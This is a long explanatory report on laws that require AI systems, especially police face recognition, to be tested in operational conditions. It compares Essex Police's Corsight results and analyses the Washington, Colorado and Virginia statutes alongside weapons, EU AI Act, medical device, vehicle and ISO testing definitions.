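# Laws that require AI systems to be tested in operational conditions, and how they are carried out

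## What operational testing is and which laws require it

Operational testing means testing a complete system where it will be used, with the people who will operate it and on the population it will serve. The US Congress has required it of major weapons for decades. Legislators have recently begun to require it of algorithms, such as the face matching software that police forces buy. They worry that a system can do well on a fixed dataset but badly in use, because the cameras, patients, roads, operators and settings differ from those present when the data was collected.

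Essex Police, in the east of England, uses Corsight's face matching software to look for wanted and missing people in the street. The UK's National Physical Laboratory, in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), ran the software on recorded street video and found that it recognised 89% of the people it should have. University of Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past the force's own cameras. At the same sensitivity setting, the system recognised 50.7% of the people it was looking for, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The places, people and watchlists (the sets of faces the system searches for) differed between the two tests, so nobody can attribute the gap to a single cause, but a force that had seen only the first result would have expected the system to recognise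 far more people than it did in the second test.

### Benchmark, scenario and operational tests

Specialists in biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies, distinguish three kinds of test: technology, scenario and operational evaluations. A technology evaluation is what most people call a benchmark test. The international standards body ISO describes the first two in one standard (ISO 2007) and covers operational evaluation in another (ISO 2012). Corsight's software has been through tests resembling all three kinds.

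In a benchmark test, the tester runs the algorithm alone on data collected earlier. The best-known benchmark for faces is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test), run by NIST, the US standards institute. Companies submit prototype algorithms as sealed software libraries, and NIST runs them all on the same photographs (NIST, 2020). These include real mugshots, visa pictures and images from border kiosks (*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, 2025). Corsight's 2022 entry produced between 5 and 11 false matches per 10,000 comparisons across four demographic groups, according to Essex Police's *Equality impact assessment* of its use of the software (Jennings, 2026).

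A benchmark result like that is good for ranking vendors and tracking progress from year to year, since anyone with the data can repeat the test. It is a poor guide to how the product will behave in a particular street. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (2022), a testing group inside the US contractor SAIC, gave Maryland's legislature the example of a camera that cannot find the faces of people with darker skin. A benchmark would not reveal this fault, because it uses pictures already taken by other cameras. The pictures can also become outdated. When travellers began wearing masks during the pandemic, the usual datasets no longer resembled the people at the airport.

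In a scenario test, volunteers use the complete system, including the camera, in a staged setting that imitates its real use. The US Department of Homeland Security tested Corsight's software this way at its 2022 Biometric Technology Rally in Maryland, where testers evaluated 40 combinations of equipment and software over 11 days, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. Corsight took part under the alias "Tioga", and Jennings gives its rate of correct identification as 99.8%. The organisers knew who every volunteer was, so they could compare groups fairly. Controlled conditions also help testers find the causes of differences in accuracy. In a 2018 scenario study, the Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory traced much of the difference in accuracy between skin tones to the cameras, which earlier discussion of bias had largely ignored.

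But the Maryland test simulated a travel checkpoint, where the task was to process small groups of travellers without photographing bystanders. The 99.8% result does not apply to a different use, such as a shopping street, where people look at their phones and block each other from view.

The Cambridge study comes closest to an operational test. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe 188 actors walking past cameras that police were using from marked vans in Chelmsford. By February 2026 the force had counted 76 deployments, about 2.6 million faces, 350 positive alerts and four false ones, but those figures don't measure the share of wanted people who walked past unnoticed. The researchers needed actors because testers can count the misses if they put the faces of known people on the watchlist and send those people past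 the camera.

Testers control very little in an operational test, so they can seldom explain a poor result, and a good result may not hold elsewhere. *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities* (Vemury, 2022), a presentation for the Department of Homeland Security, lists accuracy across race and skin tone among the things operational testing cannot determine, presumably because nobody records the race of passers-by. The Cambridge researchers partly solved this problem by bringing participants whose age, sex and ethnicity they knew.

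Some tests fall between the categories, and the 89% came from one of them. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's benchmark that their NEC software performed well. They wanted to know how it performed in operation, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). So in 2022, test subjects mingled with the crowd at five live deployments in London and Cardiff (Mansfield, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, 2023). The testers saved the video and replayed it later, with no police operator involved. The National Physical Laboratory then used the same recordings to test Corsight's software and classed the exercise as a technology evaluation. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes it as an assessment of performance in "real-world operational environments".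 The crowds and the weather were real, but the cameras were not in Essex and no officer had to decide what to do about an alert, so the Corsight test was a benchmark test on unusually realistic data.

Tests of the same product may also cover different software. NIST tested "Corsight_003", the Department of Homeland Security tested "Tioga" and the National Physical Laboratory tested "Apollo 4", and it is unclear how much software the three have in common. Vendors update their algorithms often, and the Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory advises buyers to check that the version tested is the version they are buying.

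### Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

Face matching software compares two faces and produces a similarity score. If the score passes a set threshold, the system reports a match. It makes a false match when it reports a match between two different people, and a missed match, or "false non-match" in the technical literature, when it fails to match two pictures of the same person.

Police forces usually count people rather than comparisons. The false alert rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly reports as being on it. The true positive identification rate is the share of watchlisted people passing the camera whom the system correctly reports. It missed the other 11% on the recorded video and the other 49.3% in Chelmsford.

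Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. After a deployment in Southend in October 2024, Essex Police staff replayed the footage with the threshold at 40 instead of the usual 55. Nine people triggered alerts, including five the live system had already picked out. The other four looked like people on the watchlist whom the system had missed at 55, though Jennings calls the visual check inconclusive.

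An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold used to measure it. *About Face* (2021), a survey of how researchers and companies evaluate face recognition, says that when Amazon was criticized for its product's accuracy on some demographic groups, it re-tested at a higher threshold and claimed better performance. Its police clients were using the much lower default. Thresholds also don't carry over from one product to another. Biometric Update reported that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had noticed Essex Police proposing a threshold of "0.6 or above" based on tests of NEC's software, which the force does not use.

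The length of the watchlist matters as well, because the system compares each passer-by with every face on it. Let *f* be the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* the number of faces on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of a false alert for one person is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small.

NIST compares vendors at a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. At that rate, a passer-by who isn't on a watchlist of 1,800 faces would have a roughly 83% chance of setting off an alert, which would be unworkable, and no police force operates that way. At Essex's threshold and the same watchlist size, the National Physical Laboratory put the false alert rate at about 1 in 57,000 people, which implies roughly one false match in 100 million comparisons. The NIST rate is per comparison, while the false alert rate is per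 person and was measured at a different threshold, so a buyer who treats one as the other will be badly wrong.

### Who runs the test

Three parties can do the testing. The vendor, which develops or sells the system, knows it best and has the most to gain from a flattering result. The deployer, such as a police force or hospital, knows its own conditions but may lack the statistical skill, and may already have committed money and reputation to the purchase. An independent tester has no stake in the result and no part in building, selling or using the system.

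Essex Police had evidence from its supplier, its own test and independent testers, but the order in which it came weakened it. During procurement, the force asked its supplier, Corsight, for independent results, and Corsight provided results from tests run by NIST and the Department of Homeland Security. In July 2024 the force ran its own acceptance test with police officers as subjects, and recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45. Jennings lists ten criteria for this test but does not say how many officers walked past the cameras. Deployments began that August. The Cambridge street test followed in February 2025 and the National Physical Laboratory's work came after that, so the force was using the system on the public before any independent tester had examined it in Essex. The force did not answer when Computer Weekly asked why it had not done or commissioned its own testing before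 deployment.

Independence also depends on keeping the test material from the vendor. A company that has the test images can train its algorithm on them, which the Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory compares to seeing an exam's questions and answers in advance.

European product law adds two kinds of organisation to the list. One is the notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products, including many medical devices, before they are sold. The manufacturer usually pays the notified body, which mainly reviews the manufacturer's evidence rather than running its own trials.

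A technical service is an organisation that a vehicle approval authority appoints to carry out or witness approval tests. The authority decides whether to grant approval.

### Statute, regulation and guidance

Some duties to test are set by statute, which only a legislature can repeal. Washington's *RCW 43.386.040* (2020) requires state and local agencies to test a face recognition service "in operational conditions" before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Colorado adopted nearly the same wording, but Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-18-304* includes an exemption that removes the duty if the vendor takes part in NIST's benchmark, whatever the score. Colorado therefore accepts the benchmark in place of operational testing, although it cannot show how the service performs in operational conditions.

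Congress set much stricter testing requirements for weapons. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon system may not go beyond low-rate initial production until operational testing is complete. The Pentagon's test director must approve the plan beforehand and report on the results. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except in roles they would also fill in combat. A study based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing.

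A regulation made under a statute is also binding, but an executive agency writes it and can revise it without a new vote of the legislature. For example, California's legislature told the motor vehicle department to make rules for driverless cars, and the department has since rewritten them. An EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is different because it is itself legislation. It applies directly in every member state, and changing it takes another regulation. The National Law Review reported that EU lawmakers needed an amending regulation in July 2026 to postpone the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

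Requirements set by guidance are the least secure, because the body that issued the guidance can withdraw it. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued a memorandum instructing federal agencies to test certain AI systems in a real-world context. The office replaced the memorandum thirteen months later, under a new president.

People who use guidance can also mistake it for law. The National Physical Laboratory says that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, "suggests" a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. Jennings calls the same figure a "national and legal requirement". The underlying law, the Equality Act 2010, is broader and vaguer. It obliges public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and it does not mention testing software. In 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that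 South Wales Police had not done enough under that duty to check its face matching software for bias.

The regimes below are not equally binding. British police have no dedicated testing statute, and the EU AI Act requires testing but does not require any of it to take place in real-world conditions.

| Regime | Who must test | When | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington: face matching | State or local agency | Before deployment | The agency |
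| Colorado: face matching | Agency, unless vendor is in NIST's benchmark | Before deployment | The agency |
| Britain: police face matching | Police force, under equality duty | No fixed date | The force or a commissioned laboratory |
| EU: medical devices | Manufacturer | Before sale | Manufacturer with clinicians; notified body often reviews |
| EU: automated vehicles | Manufacturer | Before approval | Manufacturer and technical service |
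| California: driverless cars | Manufacturer | Before public deployment | Manufacturer |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Vendor | Before sale | Vendor |
| France: video surveillance trial | The state | During the trial | Police and transport operators; committee evaluates |
| US: major weapons | Defense Department | Before full-rate production | Military testers |
| US: federal agencies' high-impact AI | Agency | Before use | The agency |

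## Finding out whether the duty applies: face matching laws in US states

If a police department in Washington State wants to search a mugshot database with face matching software, its lawyer first has to work out whether the law requires an operational test. The testing duty is one short section of the Revised Code of Washington's chapter *Facial Recognition* (2020), and its reach depends on definitions and exemptions elsewhere in the chapter. A lawyer in Colorado would also have to check the exemption for vendors that take part in NIST's benchmark. Virginia requires a minimum score on that benchmark instead of an operational test.

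### When Washington's duty applies

The duty applies only if an agency uses face matching to make decisions with serious enough effects, and the section on human review lists those decisions. They include decisions to grant or refuse loans, housing, insurance, school places, jobs, health care or basic necessities such as food, as well as decisions in criminal justice and any that affect civil rights. A search for a suspect falls under criminal justice. A city archive that used the software to sort old photographs by who is in them probably would not have to test it.

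A police lawyer would have a weak argument that the software makes no decisions because it only suggests candidates for an officer to choose from, though departments often describe their systems this way. The human review section covers the same decisions in nearly the same words, and it requires a trained person with authority to change each decision to review it. If a decision didn't count whenever a person was involved, that section would have nothing to apply to.

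The exemptions are more useful to an agency that wants to avoid testing. None of the chapter applies where a federal regulation or order requires the agency to use a particular service, where the agency is helping a federal agency carry out a task set by Congress, or where it is working with a federal agency to check travellers' identities at an airport or seaport. The agency must still report these uses to its "legislative authority", which for a city means the council. The state licensing department is also exempt when it matches driver's licence photographs. The definition of a facial recognition service excludes unlocking a phone with a face and software that only blurs faces in a recording before its release.

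The law, which took effect on 1 July 2021, gives older systems a grace period. An agency with a service already under contract on that date doesn't have to report publicly on it until the contract comes up for renewal or extension. MRSC, which publishes guidance for Washington's local governments, tells them to study existing services once the current contract expires. The grace period doesn't expressly cover the operational test, but the test has to come before deployment, so a system already running in 2021 seems not to need one until the agency puts it to a new use, at least.

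### What the agency and the vendor must do

The testing section is only two sentences long, and the first imposes the duty to test "in operational conditions". The chapter doesn't define that phrase, though it defines twelve other terms. It also doesn't specify how many searches to run, what result counts as a pass or who must do the testing, and the agency doesn't have to publish the results. A department that ran twenty searches on photographs of its own officers could plausibly claim to have complied.

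Under the second sentence, the agency must take reasonable steps to get the best results by following "all guidance provided by the developer". This is sensible because operators can get bad results from a good system by using unsuitable pictures or the wrong threshold, and the developer knows the system's limits. But it also gives the company selling the product some influence over how the product is tested. If the guidance recommends sharp, front-facing photographs, a test that follows it will leave out the blurred camera stills that detectives often have. The lawyer should therefore ask whether detectives will follow the same guidance after the test, because if they won't, the test does not reproduce operational conditions.

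Before it develops, buys or uses a service, the agency must also write an "accountability report". It must take public comments, hold at least three community meetings and publish the final version at least 90 days before putting the system into use. The report must identify the vendor and version and describe the agency's processes for "periodically undertaking operational tests", so one test before launch is not enough. The law does not set how often the agency must test, but the report must be updated every two years, which would be a natural time to repeat the test.

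The report must also cover false matches and explain how the agency will address "error rates, determined independently, greater than one percent". An agency whose system exceeds 1% need only give that explanation. It is unclear which errors the percentage covers. If it means false matches per comparison, the threshold is very loose, because each search of a database of 10,000 people would return about 100 wrong matches at that rate. If it includes missed matches, the threshold is very strict for live street cameras, as the 49.3% miss rate in Chelmsford suggests. The words "determined independently" probably rule out the agency's own test as a source for the figure, so most agencies would look to NIST for it.

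A separate section says that an agency deploying a service must require the vendor to offer an application programming interface (API), or some other technical means, for independent tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. An API lets another program send images to the software and receive its results. The vendor chooses the form of access. With an API, testers could usefully try the software on images that NIST has never used, but they would learn nothing about the agency's cameras or officers. The law doesn't require anyone to run these tests.

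If an independent test finds "material unfair performance differences", the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce them. The tester must give the vendor the method and data in enough detail to reproduce the result, and an engineer would need both to find the fault. However, this also gives the vendor the test images, so a better score on them afterwards is weak evidence of improvement. The agency may keep using the system throughout, and nobody has to approve the plan or check that it worked.

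### Enforcement, and a stricter bill that failed

The chapter has no enforcement section, sets no penalty for skipping the test, appoints no regulator to ask about it and gives members of the public no specific right to sue. The agency sends its accountability report to the council, or to the state's technology services board if it is a state agency, and the recipient must post the report online. In practice, a defence lawyer is the person most likely to ask about a missing test, because agencies must tell criminal defendants before trial that they used face matching on them.

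A bill from the previous year, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019), would instead have kept agencies under the state's existing restrictions on biometric data until the attorney general certified that independent testers had examined the five most widely used systems "under operational conditions". The tests had to show no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age, singly or in combination. A 15-member task force would then have reported on the technology's consequences, and the legislature would have had to pass a further law before the restrictions ended. Anyone could have gone to court to stop a violation. People subjected to unlawful face matching could have claimed at least $1,000 in damages, and courts could not have admitted its results as evidence.

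This bill would have taken testing away from the agencies and vendors, and one round of tests would have served the whole state. A single round seems unlikely to have reproduced the cameras and working habits of every agency, so "operational conditions" would have come to mean typical conditions. The pass mark was also badly chosen. A very large test can detect differences between groups that are too slight to matter, while a small one often misses real differences, so a vendor hoping to pass would have wanted the smallest test possible.

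The 2019 bill did not pass, but a 2020 bill became law. Microsoft supported the 2020 bill, and its prime sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company at the time. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), only Nguyen and a Microsoft representative spoke for the bill before the House technology committee, and seven people spoke against it. Staff summarised the testimony by side, not by witness, but readers can usually guess which group made which argument.

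Supporters argued that the bill would let useful applications continue while guarding against harm, and that thoughtful regulation had often improved markets for both customers and producers. Civil liberties opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington and groups representing defence lawyers, thought the bill was too weak. The summary records calls for a moratorium until a task force had reported. It also records three complaints that apply to the law as passed: that agencies would face no consequences for failing to report problems, that nobody would have to approve a vendor's mitigation plan, and that independent testing would take place while agencies were already using the software on the public.

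The Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs opposed the bill too, presumably because, in the summary's words, it "restricts law enforcement's ability to enforce public safety laws". The Security Industry Association, a trade body whose representative Jake Parker also testified against the bill, probably made the argument about small developers. Many of them build software only for governments, so having to open it to outside testers would burden them more than it would a company that already sells through an API. The summary records a request that they be allowed to meet the independent testing requirement by taking part in NIST's evaluation instead.

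The Association of Washington Cities' *Bill establishing facial recognition regulations receives a hearing* (2020) objected to the number of reports and asked for a single annual one. The final law requires even less, with an update only every two years. Legislators also dropped the House committee's requirements that councils approve each report and that agencies suspend existing systems until they complied. But they tightened the clause on independent tests. Under the committee's version, a vendor had to act on bad results only if it reasonably judged the test valid. The final law removed that condition and added the 90-day deadline.

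No Washington agency report describing an operational test has been found. One may still exist, because local agencies file with their own councils, port commissions and airport boards rather than in a central register. State agencies file with the technology services board, and their notices and reports appear on the *Facial Recognition* page of WaTech, the state's technology agency. The only filing found so far is WaTech's own. In *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents*, Kehoe (2023), WaTech's director, raised the possibility of letting residents prove their identity online with their face or voice. The project was in its early stages, so there was nothing yet to test, and Kehoe promised to follow the law if it went ahead with face matching.

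### How Colorado waived the test

The security industry got in Colorado what it had failed to get in Washington. Senators Hansen and Buckner introduced Senate Bill 22-113 in 2022. Counsel Stack's copy of the resulting law lists the same decisions as triggers for the test as Washington's law does. The Senate's business, labor and technology committee heard the bill on 23 February. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association again testified against it. Michael Phibbs, for the state's police chiefs, and David Shipley, for a consortium through which Colorado police agencies share records, asked for amendments. Professor Margot Kaminski and two others spoke in support.

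Hansen handed out five amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (L.006) added a new subsection (4) to the testing section. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB22-113* (2022), the committee adopted it without objection about a minute after adopting the previous amendment. The summary includes no discussion of L.006 and does not identify who asked for it. The record doesn't connect the amendment to the Security Industry Association, an obvious candidate given the request in Washington, and the police groups also wanted changes. The governor signed the bill on 8 June 2022, according to LegiScan's *CO SB113* (2022).

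The waiver in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Use of facial recognition service* covers more than the operational test. If the vendor is "a participant" in NIST's ongoing vendor test, subsection (4) removes both the operational test and the duty to follow the developer's guidance, which are in subsection (1). It also removes the vendor's duty to allow independent tests and the 90-day mitigation plan, which are in subsection (2).

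A company can count as a participant without having entered the version it sells, or even the relevant test. NIST runs a one-to-one test, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, and a one-to-many test, which searches a database for a face. Clearview AI, whose software police use to search billions of images from the internet, entered only the one-to-one test at first, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*. It joined the one-to-many test the following month, in November 2021. If the Colorado law had been in force between the two entries, the first would apparently have been enough for the waiver. The statute also still uses the evaluation's old name, though a court would probably accept its successor.

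A Colorado agency that the waiver frees from operational testing must still describe its processes for "periodically undertaking operational tests", according to FindLaw's copy of the section on accountability reports. Police departments have filled in that part of the report with NIST results.

### Brighton's report and others like it

CPR News (2024) reported that by July 2024 only six Colorado agencies, most of them very small, had full authorisation to use face matching in investigations. One of the six was the police department in Brighton, a city north-east of Denver. It planned to use Lumen, an investigation tool from the data company LexisNexis, with face matching software from Rank One Computing (ROC). An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software searches the shared mugshots of agencies in the consortium and returns a ranked list of candidates.

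The testing section of the Brighton Police Department's *Facial Recognition Accountability Report* (2024) begins by saying that ROC had submitted its software to NIST "as required by" subsection (4), but that subsection is the waiver, not a requirement. The section then lists six NIST series the software had entered, including one on paperless travel, which has little to do with searching mugshots for a suspect. The report describes no test by Brighton's officers and no plan for periodic tests.

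As evidence of accuracy, the department reports that the software ranked eighth out of 388 algorithms on frontal mugshots and in the top ten for every type of investigative search. The footnote cites an announcement on ROC's own website that the company "dominates" NIST's latest benchmarks. The ranking may well be correct, but a police department that has done no testing of its own should at least take the figures from NIST. A rank also doesn't give an error rate, so the software could miss almost nobody, or it could rank eighth in a field where every product is poor.

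Brighton does give one error rate, a false match rate of 0.01871% for West African women aged 65 to 99, the group on which the software performed worst. This is far below the law's 1% mark, but a search of a database of 10,000 women from that group would still produce about two false matches at the threshold NIST used. Brighton's officers may see more or fewer, because Lumen shows them a ranked list and Brighton's report doesn't give a minimum score for appearing on it.

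The mugshot ranking is a poor guide to Brighton's planned use in any case. Mugshots are taken in good light, with the subject cooperating. The department's report lists blur, glare, low light, camera height and the angle of the face as the main influences on picture quality, and these are common problems in footage from a shop or a doorbell. The department relies on the investigator to deal with false matches by studying the candidates and finding other evidence before making an arrest. Nobody appears to have measured how well Brighton's investigators do this. The department cites New York City's heavy use without a known false arrest, but that is weak evidence of how often officers in another city will pick the wrong face.

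The police in Mead, a smaller town nearby, had written much the same thing nine months earlier. The Mead Police Department's *Facial Recognition Use and Accountability Report* (2023) cites subsection (4) and the same six NIST series, for an earlier version of the software. It also includes a warning, missing from Brighton's report, that accuracy may suffer if an agency's own images are "fundamentally dissimilar" to those used in training and testing. That is a good reason to run an operational test, although the department relied on the waiver.

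Aurora, a much larger city, followed in 2025 with draft reports on Lumen and Clearview. The council approved both systems by five votes to two on 20 October, according to Westword's *Aurora Approves Controversial AI Facial Surveillance*. Westword quotes a sentence from the Lumen report about the software ranking matches to simplify human review. The same sentence appears almost word for word in the Mead and Brighton reports, so the three departments probably worked from a common template. It is unconfirmed whether Aurora's testing sections also rely on NIST results, but the waiver would be available to the city because both of its vendors have taken part in NIST's evaluation.

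Published accounts of the Aurora reports concentrate on safeguards after the search. An operator would check the list of candidates, a colleague would review the choice and a supervisor would approve it, Sentinel Colorado reported. The drafts also provided for audits and for suspending the software if error rates or disparities became too high, but did not set the levels that would trigger a suspension, according to Biometric Update's *Aurora, Colorado police move closer to using facial recognition technology*. The department would struggle to calculate an error rate without a test or some other way of finding out who the people in the pictures are. The City of Aurora's *Facial Recognition* page records that one of the three community meetings in December 2025 had no attendees, in person or online.

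### Virginia's accuracy floor

Virginia also relies on NIST, but sets minimum performance standards. When it lifted a statewide ban on police face matching in 2022, it became the first state to require a NIST evaluation of police systems, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Under the Code of Virginia, the state's purchasing division may approve only software that NIST has evaluated. The algorithm must have scored at least 98% true positives on one or more NIST datasets "relevant to the application", with minimal variation between demographic groups. Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight* reported that the division had approved 15 algorithms by August 2024.

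This improves on Colorado's waiver because a vendor can fail. It also means towns don't have to interpret NIST's results themselves. But a vendor can pass with a good result on just one dataset, and a true positive rate covers only searches for people who are in the database. It doesn't show how often the software returns a convincing lookalike when the suspect isn't there, which can put an innocent person under suspicion.

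In another criticism of the 98% figure, the ACLU of Missouri points out that a NIST search can count as a success if the right face is anywhere among the candidates returned. Police often set their software to return many candidates, sometimes hundreds. An officer still has to pick out the right face, and may pick the wrong one. The ACLU argues that in practice, false matches might also push the right person off the list.

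The Virginia State Police's *2022 Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2024) cites NIST's periodic tests as the force's quality assurance. It links to the one-to-one results, though searching a mugshot database is a one-to-many task. According to the report, the vendor's algorithms also update automatically during routine maintenance. Unless someone checks the version each time, the force could end up running software that NIST has not yet tested, even if an earlier version was approved.

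Few police agencies in Virginia have used face matching, so there is little evidence of whether the minimum standard works. The Virginia State Police (2025) reported no searches. In November 2025 the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) found that no local or campus police department had reported using face matching in 2023 or 2024. The agency then surveyed 199 of these departments, and three of the 154 that gave usable replies had used it. Two had withheld their data to protect investigations, as the law allows, and the third did not know about the reporting requirement. The reviewers made no recommendations because they had no usage data to analyse.

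Police in the city of Bristol started a programme in June 2025, too late to be included in the review. The legislature also set an expiry date for the 2022 law, which the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval* (2022) gives as 1 July 2026 for campus police. The state's online code still contained the campus section, including its 98% minimum, in July 2026.

### Can a NIST result replace a field test?

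There is a good case for accepting NIST's results. NIST ranks vendors fairly, and it has enough photographs to measure errors that occur once in many thousands of comparisons. A town police department could never collect that many. If every department ran its own small test instead, the results would be noisy and hard to compare, and some departments would buy worse software because it happened to do well on a few dozen searches.

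Cost also matters, because a field test with paid volunteers could easily cost more than the software. Aurora expected to pay about $32,000 for its first year of Clearview and nothing extra for Lumen, according to Sentinel Colorado. In Virginia, where the law requires no such test, lack of money was already among the most common reasons departments gave for not using face matching.

These are strong reasons to use NIST's results when choosing a product, but much weaker reasons to skip testing it afterwards. NIST doesn't test with Brighton's doorbell footage or settings, and it doesn't measure whether Brighton's detectives choose the right face from the list. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) pointed out that NIST cannot confirm that the programs it evaluates perform like those in use across the country.

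An operational test of a system like Lumen need not be expensive, because officers search for faces after a crime, so no one has to walk past a camera. A department could take pictures from closed cases where it is certain who the person was, have its usual operators search for them at the usual settings, and count how often they picked the right person. To measure false matches, it would add pictures of people who are not in the database and count how often the operators picked somebody anyway.

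Departments could also share the work. The Commission recommended that Congress direct NIST to develop an operational testing protocol, which would spare each agency from developing its own. In Colorado, Lumen draws on the databases of more than 140 law enforcement agencies, according to Westword. Agencies that use its face matching tool could pool their closed cases for one large test of the software and the shared mugshots. Each would then need only a smaller check of its own pictures and officers.

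## Specifying the operational conditions

Washington's law does not define "operational conditions", so a police department testing a service has to decide for itself what they are. The Washington State Legislature required the test before an agency deploys a service "in the context in which it will be used", so the conditions are presumably those of the department's own cameras, officers and searches. Colorado's law also leaves the phrase out of its definitions (Colorado Revised Statutes, *C.R.S. Section 24-18-301*).

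The definitions that Washington does supply help a little. *RCW 43.386.010* separates identification (one-to-many) from verification (one-to-one), which NIST also tests separately. A good result at one task is weak evidence about the other, so a specification should begin by naming the task. Colorado's testing section, in Public.Law's copy, adds that an agency doesn't have to collect data for the vendor or give the vendor any data to carry out the test, so it can keep its test pictures to itself.

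### How other laws and standards define the conditions

American weapons law has the most demanding wording. *10 USC 139* defines operational testing as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions", of a weapon or a key component, to find out whether it is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". This wording rules out tests with a hand-picked crew. The U.S. Code also bars testers from relying "exclusively" on simulation or on programme documents such as design specifications, though they may use both alongside a field test. The statute lets testers choose the enemy, the climate and the length of the battle, and people can disagree about what is realistic.

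The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is more specific about the conditions for testing military systems that use AI, although it doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. Testers must define the "operational space", meaning the full range of conditions the system will encounter, and gather evidence across that whole range. They must hold back a set of test data that the developers never see, with some cases like those in the training data and some unlike them. The test plan must cover circumstances that could push the system outside its expected limits, including data tampering. Testers must also find out whether operators notice unexpected behaviour and can react to it.

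The EU AI Act's definition of "testing in real-world conditions" is partly circular. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as temporarily testing a system for the purpose its vendor intends, in real-world conditions and "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". This rules out laboratories and simulations but doesn't describe the conditions that a test needs. Those have to come from the system's intended purpose, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the vendor gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. In effect, the vendor writes the conditions in which it will test. It must also write a testing plan that covers, among other things, the places, population and period of the test. According to the EU AI Act's *Article 60*, the Commission is to specify the plan's detailed elements. The European Union's *Regulation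 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, opened this kind of testing to more products but didn't change the definitions of "testing in real-world conditions" and "intended purpose".

US design controls for medical devices used to call for testing under "actual or simulated use conditions" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Quality System Regulation*, 2015). The FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) removed that wording when they replaced most of the agency's own text with a reference to ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. The change took effect on 2 February 2026 (eCFR, *21 CFR 820*, 2026).

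Manufacturers can still validate their products under simulated conditions, though readers now have to follow two references to find where the rule allows it. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA replaced its own definition of design validation with the definitions clause of ISO 9000, a general standard on quality management. That clause defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A note to the definition allows the conditions of use to be real or simulated. A company that makes software for reading scans can therefore satisfy this rule by testing the software in a simulated reading room, though other rules may require clinical evidence.

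Rules for automated vehicles start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the vehicle to drive itself. The usual definition comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and covers weather, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic. A shuttle's domain might be dry roads in one district, in daylight, below 50 km/h. Here too the company under test sets the conditions, and it can make the test easier by keeping them narrow, but the vehicle is then allowed to drive itself in fewer places. Washington's statute has no express limit of this kind, so a police department that tested its cameras only in daylight could try to argue that it may use them at night. The domain describes conditions but doesn't provide a test method, so testers still have to decide what to do at its edge, for instance when rain starts halfway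 through the shuttle's trip.

The biometric standards contain the definition closest to what a Washington department needs. Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) defines an operational evaluation as one that measures performance "in a specific application environment using a specific target population". The target population is the people on whom the system will be used, so a group of volunteers in a mock-up doesn't qualify. Part 6 (2012) covers the method. It excludes laboratory tests and allows the people, the surroundings and the system to vary as they do in ordinary use, which makes the test hard to repeat. A department that had followed Part 6 could give a defence lawyer a respectable explanation of how it had interpreted the statutory phrase. Part 6 is old, however, and a revision began in March 2026, according to *Biometric performance testing and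 reporting*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN.

The table compares what each definition fixes. "Open" means that the choice falls to whoever writes the test.

| Definition | Place | Population | Operators | Workload | Adversaries | May simulation count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and Colorado | Context of use | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| US weapons statute | The field | Open | Typical military users | Open | Implied by "combat" | Not on its own |
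| Pentagon AI manual | Full operational space | Representative data | Human and machine together | Testers measure it | Yes | As a complement to live data |
| EU AI Act | Outside a laboratory | Vendor's plan states it | Open | Open | Open | No |
| US device quality rule | Open | Follows intended use | Follows intended use | Open | Open | Yes |
| Operational design domain | Roads, weather, hours | Traffic | Open | Open | Open | Other rules decide |
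| ISO/IEC biometric standards | Actual site | Target population | Open | As in ordinary use | Out of scope | No |

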